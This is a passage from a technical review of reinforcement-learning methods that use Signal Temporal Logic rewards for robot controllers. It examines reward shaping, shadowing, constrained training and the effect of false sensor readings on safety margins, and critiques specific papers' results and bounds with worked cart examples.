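Another mismatch is that reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the score for "always" is a minimum over time. The cart that rolled towards the wall had safety margins of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres, which add up to 14. A cart that waits far away and then lunges might have margins of 9, 9, 9, 9 and −1 metres, which add up to 35 even though it broke the rule. Using the margin as the reward at every step would therefore favour the violation.

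An engineer could avoid the mismatch by giving no reward until the run ends and then using the score as the reward. But a single number gives little information about which of several hundred actions were good. Most research on the subject tries to give rewards earlier without changing which behaviour receives the most reward overall.

### Adding recent history to the state

Aksaray and colleagues handle formulas of the form $\Box_{[0,T]}\varphi$ or $\Diamond_{[0,T]}\varphi$, where $\varphi$ has at most one further layer of time operators. Scoring $\varphi$ at one moment takes only a short stretch of the run. If $\varphi$ looks $h$ seconds ahead and the controller acts every $\Delta t$ seconds, the stretch contains

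$$\tau=\left\lceil \frac{h}{\Delta t}\right\rceil+1$$

states. They make this stretch the new state, so that the score of $\varphi$ depends only on what the learner currently observes.

They then replace the minimum or maximum over time with a sum. Starting from the log-sum-exp smoothing, they drop the logarithm and pay, at each step,

$$R_t=\begin{cases} e^{\beta\rho_t} & \text{for } \Diamond_{[0,T]}\varphi\\ -e^{-\beta\rho_t} & \text{for } \Box_{[0,T]}\varphi,\end{cases}$$

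where $\rho_t$ is the score of $\varphi$ on the latest stretch. Their experiments use $\beta = 50$. For an "always" formula, a stretch that scores 0.1 then costs 0.007 and a stretch that scores −0.1 costs 148, so bad stretches dominate the sum much as the worst moment decides a minimum.

In the harder of their two tests, a simulated agent on a 16-cell grid had to visit each of two regions within every 2-step window. They trained it with Q-learning, which estimates future reward for every state-action pair. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy satisfied the formula in 93.6 per cent of test runs, compared with 73.2 per cent when they replaced $\rho_t$ with a yes-or-no value. Their explanation is that the numerical score gives partial credit for near misses, while yes-or-no rewards leave the learner searching at random until it happens to succeed.

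They also state a guarantee that the resulting policy's expected score is at most $\ln(T-\tau+2)/\beta$ below the best possible. The proof assumes that maximising the average of a quantity is the same as maximising the average of its logarithm. That holds if each policy always produces the same run, but not when chance plays a part. For example, with an "eventually" formula over eight steps and $\beta = 50$, a steady policy might always peak at a score of 1, while a risky policy peaks at 1.1 half the time and at −1 otherwise. The steady policy's expected total reward is at most $8e^{50}$, while the risky policy's is at least $\tfrac12 e^{55}$, about nine times as much, although its average score is only 0.05. For "always" formulas, the distortion instead gives rare bad runs more weight, which suits a safety rule.

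The drawback of this method is that it enlarges the state. The 16 cells became 676 possible three-step histories. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, a rule about the next 2 seconds needs a state made of 101 ordinary states.

### Scoring short windows

*Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) changes when the learner receives its reward and leaves the state unchanged. For a formula $\Box\varphi$, the method removes the outer "always" and cuts the run into short windows. Once a window is complete, each state in it receives the score of $\varphi$ on the part of the window that follows. The reward arrives at most one window late and reflects what the next few actions led to.

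One test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The formula required that, at every moment, the drone be on course to come within 5 centimetres of its goal in the next 5 seconds, while turning no faster than 5 degrees a second. The reward covered a window of only 100 steps of 5 milliseconds, or half a second, which is a tenth of the time the formula allows. A drone on course to arrive in 3 seconds therefore meets the formula's deadline but still gets a negative position score. That score pushes the drone in the right direction, but the reward no longer measures how well the drone satisfies the formula.

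The drone trained with the STL reward learned faster than one trained with a hand-tuned reward and reached a higher normalised reward. But each drone was scored on its own reward, so the comparison is better evidence of which drone learned faster than of which one flies better.

### When an unmet goal hides a violation

Robot tasks usually combine a goal with a safety rule. When a formula joins the two with "and", its score is the smaller of their two scores. Suppose a cart must come within 3.5 metres of a wall at some point and always stay below 3 metres per second. In the three early training runs below, the cart never gets close enough to the wall.

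| Nearest distance (m) | Top speed (m/s) | Goal score | Safety score | Minimum | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 3.9 | 3.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.40 |

When the score is the minimum of the goal and safety scores, the run that respects the speed limit and the run that breaks it both get −0.5, because the goal score is the lower one in each. A third run, which also breaks the limit but gets 10 centimetres closer to the goal, scores highest. Training on this score would teach the cart to speed until the violation became as large as the shortfall from the goal.

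Researchers call this shadowing. Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, designed the aggregate score in the last column to avoid it. For $n$ requirements with scores $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n$, they use

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i-\delta\,\operatorname{erf}(\mu\delta)\Big),\qquad \delta=\max_i\rho_i-\min_i\rho_i,$$

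with $\mu = 0.3$ and a smooth approximation of $\delta$. The function erf rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the formula takes the average of the scores and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the best and the worst. In the table it puts the law-abiding run clearly first.

Singh and Saha acknowledge that this score is not sound. They argue that a reward does not need the right sign, because a learner can reach the desired behaviour even if every score on the way is negative. They are right about the sign, but an unsound score can also rank runs in the wrong order. For example, a cart that comes within 2.5 metres and breaks the speed limit by 0.2 scores 0.17, which is higher than the 0.10 for a cart that meets both requirements by 0.1.

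Singh and Saha prove that raising any one requirement's score raises the total, but their proof covers only points where all the scores are equal. With their setting, once the best and worst scores are more than about 1.8 apart, improving the best one slightly lowers the total. If both carts stay 2.5 metres short of the goal, the one with a top speed of 1 metre per second scores −2.37 and the one with a top speed of 5 metres per second scores −2.29, so the speeding cart again scores higher.

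Researchers trained controllers for six simulated robots with five different scores and tested each controller in 100 runs. Five of the tasks had a safety rule, such as not falling over. With the plain minimum, the controllers were safe in 99 of 100 runs on four of these tasks and in all 100 on the fifth. With the new score, they were safe in all 100 runs on four tasks and in 99 on the fifth. The main difference was in progress towards the goal. With the new score, the four-legged "ant" travelled 85 metres instead of 35, and the humanoid travelled 27 instead of 7. With log-sum-exp smoothing, the ant was safe in every run but travelled only 0.3 metres.

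### Putting a price on violations

A constrained Markov decision process can use the reward $r$ for the task and the cost $c$ for the safety formula, so that violations are recorded separately from missed goals. For a rule $\Box\varphi$, the cost can be 1 at every step where $\varphi$ fails on the most recent segment of the run, and 0 otherwise.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit $d$ on average cost into a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier. Writing $J_r$ and $J_c$ for the expected total reward and cost, it looks for

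$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r-\lambda c$.
2. Measure the average cost $\bar{J}_c$ and replace $\lambda$ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar{J}_c-d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 unsafe steps per run, $\eta$ is 2 and $\lambda$ starts at 1. If the policy averages 0.30 unsafe steps, $\lambda$ rises to 1.5 and the penalty for each unsafe step grows by half. If the average then drops to 0.01, $\lambda$ falls to 1.42. The limit determines how much weight crashes get relative to lateness, so nobody has to choose that weight.

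The limit still applies only to an average over runs. Setting it to zero is also awkward because the penalty weight can then never fall, so a single unlucky run makes the policy more cautious for the rest of training.

Junya Ikemoto and Toshimitsu Ushio published a Lagrangian method for STL constraints in 2022. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) lists it among the methods that store segments of history in the state, so treating the formula as a constraint does not remove the need for memory.

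### Giving every goal a time

Meng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the times that a formula leaves unspecified. "Reach A and reach B, each within 160 steps" does not fix the order of the visits, so there is no single next target to reward. Choosing when the robot should be in each place, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, turns the task into a sequence of ordinary goals.

Temporal grounded policy optimisation first splits a formula into conditions to reach at some moment and conditions to hold over an interval. It treats the moments left open by "eventually" and "until" as variables and picks values for them. It then trains a policy that observes these values along with the physical state, the time, the number of goals completed so far and whether the robot has broken any "avoid" rule. Storing these inputs takes much less memory than storing a full history.

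The method searches for good times using the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict future reward. It chooses times with a high predicted reward more often, but also tries random times and the best times found so far, because the critic is unreliable early in training. At deployment, the critic picks one schedule and the policy follows it.

The method excludes formulas with "or" and formulas that nest "eventually" inside "always". The cart's braking rule, which requires the cart to stop within 2 seconds whenever it comes near the wall, has both features, so the method excludes it. The tests covered up to five open times.

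Meng and colleagues ran ten STL tasks in each of five simulated environments: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a quadrotor and a four-legged ant. The baselines included the history method of Aksaray and colleagues, a similar method that stores flags instead of history, a network with learned memory, and two methods that optimise the STL score directly. Each baseline was scored on the best of ten attempts per starting position, while the new method had only one attempt.

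The new method satisfied the formula in 87.5 per cent of cases on the moving point, compared with 84.1 per cent for the history method. The gap was much larger on harder systems. The new method reached 86.5 per cent on the quadrotor and 61.6 per cent on the ant, where most baselines stayed below 10 per cent. A late arrival and a collision both count as failures, so the ant's failure rate of about 38 per cent does not show how many failures were dangerous.

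An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, shows what did the work. These are success rates on the moving point.

| Reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| STL score only | 11.7 |
| Score and penalty for broken "avoid" rules | 46.9 |
| Score, penalty and bonus for each completed goal | 49.8 |
| Score, penalty and distance to the current goal | 84.6 |
| All terms | 89.0 |

The STL score alone was nearly useless as a reward, even with the extra memory. Most of the improvement came from an obvious addition, which was to reward the robot for getting closer to its current goal. The formula mattered because it determined which goal was current.

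### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small diagram of states and arrows that tracks progress through a task. Events in the environment move the machine from one state to another along an arrow, and each arrow has a reward. The policy observes the machine's current state. Two papers from 2026 combine reward machines with STL in different ways.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, April 2026) uses STL formulas as the events in a reward machine that engineers draw by hand. One event in its highway task is "too close to the car in front for 10 steps in a row". Any STL formula can be used, but the method suits those with short horizons, because a formula with a long horizon gives little information until the run is nearly over.

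One task was to fetch a key and open a door in a grid world. The baseline used the same training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a reward only for opening the door. Each method was trained five times per grid size. The results are mean rewards, where a value near 1 means quick success and 0 means failure. Both methods scored 0.97 on a 7-by-7 grid, but on a 12-by-12 grid the machine scored 0.98 and the baseline 0.20. The machine also gave a reward for picking up the key, so part of its advantage comes from rewarding an intermediate step and not from STL itself.

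*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, August 2026) automatically translates the formula into a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks. When a rule sets a deadline, the machine adds an entry to a list and starts a clock for it, so it stores open deadlines rather than the full history. Where the formula contains an "or", the learner picks a branch as an extra action.

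The paper's worked example requires a position to settle in the region from 3 to 5 and, after that, to return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The machine distributes a total weight of 1 over its entries and gives a reward of 0.1 times the weight in good standing. At position 3.1, which is only 0.1 inside the region, it treats the system as inside with probability 0.6 and counts the remaining 0.4 as a departure. Half of that 0.4 goes back to monitoring for later departures, and half goes to a new entry that tracks whether the position returns in time. The weight on the new entry is not in good standing, so the reward is 0.08 instead of 0.1. If an entry's clock passes the deadline, the weight still there is permanently lost. Staying near the boundary lowers the reward, so training favours runs that keep a margin.

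This method covers all of STL, including nested operators and formulas with no time limit. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return below 1 gives only a lower bound on that probability, and this bound requires particular discount factors. The experiments use the usual 0.99 instead.

The list of clocks also needs a maximum length. In the experiments it could hold 50 clocks, and any further deadline counted as a failure. The cart's braking rule could need about 100 clocks at 50 steps a second, because every time step near the wall starts its own 2-second deadline.

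The tests used a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), two robot arms, a third arm that pushes an object, and a robot hand. In the easier task, a chosen position had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. In the harder task, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The baselines observed the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, or had a network with learned memory, and received the STL score as their reward at every step.

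On the easier task, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines in every environment except one of the arms, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder task, they reached optimal or nearly optimal rates, while the baselines did much worse than before. Bozkurt and colleagues present these results as learning curves, smoothed with a filter that takes the highest of several neighbouring values. This makes any method whose results fluctuate look better.

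### Tubes around a planned path

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, published in September, take the formula out of training altogether. Before training starts, a separate program computes a tube, which is a region of permitted states that moves and changes size over time. The program chooses it so that every run that stays inside satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $R(t)$, the reward is

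$$r_t=k\,\big(R(t)-\lVert x_t-c(t)\rVert\big),$$

which is positive inside the tube, greatest at the centre and negative outside. The policy needs to know only its state and the time.

The method works with any STL formula for which the program can find a tube. But a tube allows only one way of meeting the formula. If a spacecraft may pass through either of two regions, the tube goes through one of them, even if the craft has drifted to where the other is easier to reach.

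The three test systems were a wheeled robot, a cart-pole that had to swing its pole up before moving between two regions, and a spacecraft. Training took an hour for the robot and about 15 minutes for each of the others. Jagabathula and colleagues show sample runs but don't report success rates. On the spacecraft, they compare the learned controller with an earlier one that computes its actions directly from the tube. The earlier controller exceeded the actuator limit, while the learned one stayed within it.

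The cart-pole briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, exactly when the formula required the cart to be in its first target region. Leaving a tube does not always violate the formula, because the tube is usually narrower than the formula requires. Jagabathula and colleagues present the cart-pole's smooth return to the tube as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary. They concede that such an excursion could mean a collision and leave hard guarantees to future work.

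### How a learner exploits a badly shaped score

The tube reward can favour a run that violates the requirement, because it sums scores across steps, whereas the requirement is to stay inside the tube at every step. With $k = 1$, a run with ten steps half a metre inside the tube and one step a metre outside receives 4.0, while a run with all eleven steps 0.3 metres inside receives only 3.3.

Partial credit can also teach a policy to stop partway through a task. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained a cart-pole to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. The reward was 1 per step for keeping the pole up, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some of the trained policies went to A and stayed on the left, collecting about 800 per run instead of the roughly 3,000 available, because moving on risked dropping the pole and losing the steady reward.

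The researchers fixed this with another STL formula, which describes the failure itself:

$$\Diamond_{[100,200]}\Box_{[0,300]}\,(x<0).$$

The formula becomes true when the cart has stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200, and the run then ends. With this rule, all ten training attempts reached about 3,000. The fix requires someone to have noticed and described the failure, so it doesn't prevent exploits that nobody has seen yet.

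Balakrishnan and Deshmukh describe how a policy can exploit the ordinary cart-pole reward, which gives 1 for every step in which the pole is up and the cart is on its track. The policy can let the cart drift slowly to one side and still collect the reward, because the run ends before the cart reaches the edge. They call this reward hacking, the general term for collecting reward in ways the designer did not want. Their formula rules this out by requiring the cart to stay within half a unit of the centre and repeatedly come almost to a halt.

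The weights that Meng and colleagues chose could, in principle, similarly reward a controller for breaking a safety rule to reach a goal. In most of their environments, breaking an "avoid" rule subtracts 3 from the reward for each remaining step, and completing a goal adds 20. If the controller can reach the last goal on time only through an obstacle, entering the obstacle six steps before the end loses 18 and gains 20. The controller can't earn the separate bonus for a clean finish whether or not it enters the obstacle.

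### From a trained policy to a guaranteed one

Training produces a policy with a high average score or a high observed rate of satisfaction. The average score is weaker evidence that the policy satisfies the formula. If nine runs score 1 and one scores −5, the average is 0.4, which is positive even though one run in ten breaks the rule. This is why Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfaction instead.

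An observed rate is easier to interpret, but it is only an estimate and applies only under the test conditions. If a controller is safe in all 100 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), in *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*, name two ways in which a trained controller can fail. Training can settle on a mediocre policy that no small change improves, or the policy can satisfy the formula in training but fail from a starting position or in an environment it has never seen.

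BarrierNet builds the constraint into the network as a final layer that solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The earlier layers propose an action, and the final layer outputs the best action that satisfies a set of inequalities.

The inequalities come from barrier functions. For a cart that must stay more than 2 metres from a wall, the barrier is the margin $b = d-2$, and the layer requires

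$$\dot b + p\,b\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $p$ is a positive number. If the controller sets the approach speed $v$ directly, then $\dot b=-v$, and the condition becomes $v\le p\,(d-2)$. With $p = 0.5$, the cart may approach at up to 3 metres per second from 8 metres away, at 1 from 4 metres, and not at all from 2. If the earlier layers ask for 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, the layer outputs 1. The cart can slow down as gradually as it likes, but it can never cross the line.

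An "eventually" requirement needs a barrier that tightens over time. To bring the cart from 8 metres to within 3.5 metres in 4 seconds, the layer can use $b = 3.5-d+\gamma(t)$, where $\gamma$ falls steadily from 5 to 0 over those 4 seconds. Keeping $b\ge 0$ then requires the cart to be within 6 metres after 2 seconds and within 3.5 metres after 4.

Training adjusts $p$, the shape of $\gamma$ and the rest of the network together to raise the STL score. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, this gave higher scores than an earlier method with hand-designed barriers. Unlike a controller that is only rewarded for safety, a badly trained BarrierNet still obeys the inequalities, though it is clumsy or slower than necessary.

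The guarantee limits how generally the method applies. Liu and colleagues exclude "until" and nested time operators, so their method cannot handle the braking rule either. The designer must know the equations of motion, whereas the reward-based methods can learn from trial and error on a system nobody has modelled. At every step, some action within the actuators' limits must also satisfy all the inequalities at once, and no such action exists for a cart that starts too fast and too close to the wall. Finally, the layer calculates $d-2$ from the distance it receives, so the proof holds only if that distance is correct.

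## Does a safety margin in the formula protect against false sensor readings?

A robustness score of 1 leaves ample margin for a reading error of 0.1 if the error affects only a record of the run. If a controller acts on the false reading, the run itself changes, and that margin may not be enough.

### Errors in a record

The guarantee that Fainekos and Pappas gave for two similar runs also covers two records of the same run. Let $x$ be the true signal and $y$ the sensor log, and suppose that each predicate's value differs between them by at most $\delta$ at every moment. Then, for every formula $\varphi$,

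$$|\rho(\varphi,x,t)-\rho(\varphi,y,t)|\le\delta .$$

Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, and Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, both prove this kind of result by going through the operators one at a time:

- **Predicates** differ by at most $\delta$ by assumption.
- **"Not"** flips both signs, which leaves the size of the difference unchanged.
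- **"And"** takes a minimum. Suppose its two parts score $a$ and $b$ on the true signal, and $c$ and $d$ on the log. Then $c\ge a-\delta\ge\min\{a,b\}-\delta$, and the same holds for $d$, so $\min\{c,d\}\ge\min\{a,b\}-\delta$. Swapping the two signals gives the other direction.
- **"Or"** works the same way with maxima, and "always" and "eventually" are longer minima and maxima.

Renganathan leaves out "until", but its score is a maximum of minima, so the same steps cover it.

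If a log scores 1 and no predicate value is off by more than 0.1, the true run scores at least 0.9 and therefore satisfies the formula. If the log scores exactly 0.1, we can't tell whether the true run satisfies the formula, because its score could be 0.

The condition applies to predicate values, which can change by more than the readings do. The value of "at least 2 metres from the wall" changes exactly as much as the distance does. But if software calculates speed from two distance readings a tenth of a second apart, errors of 0.1 metres in opposite directions shift the speed by 2 metres per second. Both papers account for this with a Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. The score must exceed the reading error multiplied by the largest constant among the formula's predicates.

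Renganathan also covers errors with no fixed upper limit. The true signal and the log then differ in their probability of satisfying the formula by at most the probability of a score near zero plus the probability of a large error. For example, if 3 per cent of runs score within 0.1 of zero and 1 per cent contain a reading error above 0.1, their probabilities of satisfying it differ by at most 4 percentage points.

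### Errors in the loop

*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes the true margin, the ideal version of the score, as the amount of additive noise a signal can take before the verdict changes. This is right for a finished signal, but noise in a controller's input can change the controller's actions and therefore the rest of the signal.

Suppose a cart moves 2 metres per second towards a wall until its distance reading is 4 metres or less, then moves 1 more metre and stops. It must always stay more than 2 metres from the wall. In the second run below, the sensor reads 0.1 metres too high.

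| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance, accurate sensor (m) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| False reading (m) | 8.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| True distance, false readings (m) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The first run scores 1 and the second scores −1. An error of 0.1 metres has changed the score by 2.

This is consistent with the proof. In the second run, the false readings score −0.9 and the true distances score −1, so they differ by 0.1, as proved. The proof compares the true distances in a run with the readings logged during that same run, but the score of 1 comes from a run without the attack.

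Only the third reading mattered. A reading of 4.001 metres would have had the same effect as 4.1, so the score of 1 does not measure how small an error can cause a violation. Changing the formula to "always more than 2.5 metres" would not help by itself. It would lower the first run's score to 0.5, but the cart would move as before unless someone redesigned or retrained its controller.

A second cart approaches at a speed proportional to its distance reading minus 3 metres. Starting at 8 metres with accurate readings, it slows smoothly and settles at 3, so it also scores about 1. If its sensor reads 0.1 metres too high, it settles at 2.9. Unlike the first cart, which cannot tolerate an error of even a millimetre, it can tolerate errors of almost a metre.

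### A bound for one step

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, derive a limit on how much a false reading can change the score at the next step. It multiplies three Lipschitz constants:

1. A reading error of at most $\delta$ changes the policy's action by at most $L\delta$, where $L$ is the policy's constant.
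2. That change in the action moves the next true state by at most $L_sL\delta$, where $L_s$ measures how strongly actions affect the next state.
3. That shift in the state changes the score by at most $KL_sL\delta$, where $K$ is the score's constant.

The first cart has no finite $L$, because its movement jumps from 1 metre to 2 as the reading passes 4. Most neural networks have a finite $L$, but it can be very large.

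Fan and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated agent that circles between two walls. They estimated $L=0.6772$, $L_s=5.3894$ and $K=1$, and set $\delta=0.1$. Those numbers multiply to 0.365, but they state a bound of 0.3941. The difference probably comes from an extra term in their full theorem, which allows for errors the attacker makes when inferring the safety formula from recorded runs. They don't give the term's value for this test, but an error of about 0.015 in the formula's parameters would account for the gap.

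They then tried 1,000 altered readings. The score changed by 0.2085 on average, and 89.1 per cent of the changes were within the stated bound. They attribute the rest to numerical approximation and regard the result as strong support for the theory. However, it only weakly supports a safety guarantee, because about one in nine changes exceeded the bound and none should have.

A Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, but an estimate from samples finds only the steepest slope among the points tested. The estimate can be too low but, apart from rounding, never too high. For the first cart, sampling only readings above 4 metres would give an estimate of zero, however many were sampled. Comparing readings of 4 and 4.1 metres gives a slope of 10, and comparing 4 and 4.001 gives 1,000. A guarantee needs a proven upper limit on the network's response, which is a task for neural network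 verification.

The misses may have another cause. The proof correctly calculates the next state from the true state, since a false reading does not move the agent. But the equations that define the attack calculate it from the false reading. If the test used those equations, the measured changes also included the difference between the true and false starting states, which the bound leaves out.

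### How errors build up

One bad action puts the system in a different place, where even accurate readings would lead to different actions. Let $e_n$ be the distance between the true states of the attacked and unattacked runs at step $n$, and let $L_x$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state. The attacked policy's input is off by up to $e_n$ because the system has drifted and by up to $\delta$ because of the new false reading, so

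$$e_{n+1}\le L_x e_n+L_sL\,(e_n+\delta).$$

If $L_x=1$, as for an object that stays put unless something pushes it, Fan and colleagues' constants give limits of 0.36, 2.06 and 9.95 after one, two and three steps. The walls in their simulation are 2 metres apart, so the limit is useless from the second step of a 1,000-step episode onward.

This is a pessimistic calculation. It assumes that every error adds to the previous ones and that the controller never corrects any of them. Das and colleagues derive a less crude limit for linear systems with a bounded disturbance, such as wind. For a single quantity that follows $\dot x=\lambda x+w$ with $|w|\le\epsilon$, the drift after time $t$ is at most

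$$\epsilon\,\frac{e^{\lambda t}-1}{\lambda}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=-0.5$, the drift never exceeds 0.2, because a negative $\lambda$ pulls the system back after a disturbance. With $\lambda=0.5$, the disturbance grows instead, and the drift can reach 29 after 10 seconds.

The smooth cart has a negative $\lambda$. Each reading error pushes it off course, but its response to its changed position pulls it back equally strongly, so its drift never exceeds the largest reading error. A margin in the score therefore does protect this cart. The protection comes from how the cart and its controller behave together, which the score of a single run does not show.

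### Why reward uses up the margin

Training a controller to maximize reward under a cost limit tends to leave no margin below the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the limit, so every tempting policy breaks the limit. They prove that when tempting policies exist, the best policy within the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

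A mixture of two policies shows why. Suppose the limit is 25. A cautious policy has an average cost of 5 and a reward of 100, and a reckless one has a cost of 105 and a reward of 200. Following the reckless policy in one run out of five gives an average cost of 25 and a reward of 120. The cautious policy was therefore not optimal, and the same argument works against any policy that leaves part of the limit unused. (The proof allows policies to include a switch between two behaviours, which makes such mixtures possible.)

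For an optimal policy, any attack that raises the expected cost at all therefore violates the constraint. So does any attack that raises the expected reward, because every policy with a higher reward exceeds the cost limit. An attacker can therefore violate the constraint by choosing false readings that make the controller do better at its task, and an operator who watches only the reward would see nothing wrong.

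The theorem is about average cost rather than distance from a wall, so four out of five runs in the mixture could stay far from every obstacle. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and trained policies are rarely optimal. But training can similarly discourage keeping extra distance from a wall. If a shorter route earns more reward and the cost begins only at 2 metres from the wall, nothing in training favours staying 2.5 metres away.

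An engineer can counter this by making the cost begin at 2.5 metres. Training then uses up the space outside that line but not the last half metre. This is the most direct way for a margin in the formula to help, though half a metre must still be enough for the particular controller. Training that maximises the STL score differs because it directly rewards distance from the boundary.

Liu and colleagues also limit the expected cost of attacking a whole episode. If a policy $\pi$ respects the limit $d$ and an attacker $\nu$ may change each reading by up to $\epsilon$, the expected total cost satisfies

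$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le d+2CL\epsilon\,H\,(1+4\gamma HL\epsilon)\,(p+\gamma H),\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

$L$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities change with the reading, $C$ is the highest cost of one step, and $p$ is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state in one step. The repeated factor $H$ reflects how errors build up, since it grows with the number of future steps that matter.

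Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the extra cost disappears when $L$ or $\epsilon$ is zero, but it is very loose at intermediate values. If $L\epsilon=0.01$, false readings shift the probability of any set of actions by at most one percentage point. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C=1$ and $p=1$, the bound then allows an extra cost of 992, although the total discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100.

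They take the term $p$ as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support because, with these numbers, $p$ contributes at most 1 to the last factor and the allowance for later steps contributes 99.

### What a deceived monitor reports

In a simulation, researchers can score a formula on the true distances. A monitor on a real cart usually has only the readings.

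If the readings are off by at most 0.1 metres, the monitor can apply the stricter formula "always more than 2.1 metres". Any log that satisfies it comes from a run that stayed more than 2 metres from the wall. In the first cart's attacked run, a monitor with the original formula first reports a violation at second 4, when the reading is 1.1. The stricter monitor reports one at second 3, when the reading is 2.1 and the true distance is exactly 2, but it doesn't stop the cart.

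No margin is large enough if the attacker can make the sensor read anything. If the attacker holds the reading at 8 metres, the cart hits the wall at second 4 while the monitor still reports a safe score of 6.

A monitor can also miss the harm from small errors. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022), in *RobTL*, simulated an engine with a cooling system and an intrusion detector. For 100 steps, their attack subtracted a random amount of up to 1.5 degrees from the temperature sent to the controller, so that cooling started late. The share of runs with an alarm rose by at most 6 percentage points at any step, but the stress on the engine rose by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

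### Measuring resistance to manipulation

Das and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience, which they define as the largest disturbance under which a system, from a given starting state, always satisfies its formula. They consider disturbances to the system itself, but the definition also works for errors in sensor readings. Starting from 8 metres, both carts score about 1 with accurate sensors, but the first cart's resilience to over-reading is zero and the smooth cart's is 1 metre.

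Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, measure how much of its safety margin a system keeps under attack. They represent each physical quantity and its reading by separate variables and judge safety by the physical one. The attacker may alter chosen sensors, each by up to a set amount. Their main measure, forward robustness, is a ratio:

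$$\frac{\text{smallest distance from danger under attack}}{\text{smallest distance from danger without attack}}.$$

Both distances cover every state the system can reach from its permitted starting states. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not reduce the margin, and a negative ratio means it can cause a violation.

Their simplest example is a room that must stay at or below 105 degrees. It starts at 100 and warms by 1 degree a minute. A controller checks the temperature at least once a minute and turns on the cooling if the reading is above 100. With accurate readings, the room can reach 101 degrees, which leaves a margin of 4. If the sensor can be off by 0.3, a room at 100.3 degrees may read as 100 and warm to 101.3. The margin is then 3.7, and the ratio is 3.7/4, or 0.925.

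This controller switches abruptly, like the first cart's, but it handles false readings well because it can correct its errors, whereas the first cart cannot undo its extra metre. A wrong decision adds at most 1 degree, and at 101.3 degrees even the lowest possible reading turns the cooling on.

Xiang and colleagues also define backward robustness, which compares the distance from the permitted starting states to the nearest start that could lead to a violation, with and without the attack. For the room, this distance is 5 degrees in both cases, so the ratio is 1. The attack therefore doesn't reduce the margin by this measure, although it reduces it by 7.5 per cent by the other.

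Their vehicle example shows where a margin is needed. Once a second, the vehicle either accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It accelerates only if it could then still stop before reaching an obstacle. It never collides when its readings are accurate, but its margin is zero, so a speed reading off by up to 1 metre per second can cause a collision.

The researchers then changed the rule to add 2 metres per second to the sensor's speed reading, and they required a correspondingly longer starting distance. The new vehicle stays at least 2 metres from the obstacle with accurate readings and at least 0.5 metres away under the same attack, a ratio of at least 0.25. Both vehicles have the same safety formula, "distance greater than zero", so the second vehicle's protection comes from the margin in its decision rule and starting conditions.

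Xiang and colleagues checked these results with a theorem prover, which needs equations for both the controller and the physics. This is practical for a short braking rule but much harder for a large neural network.

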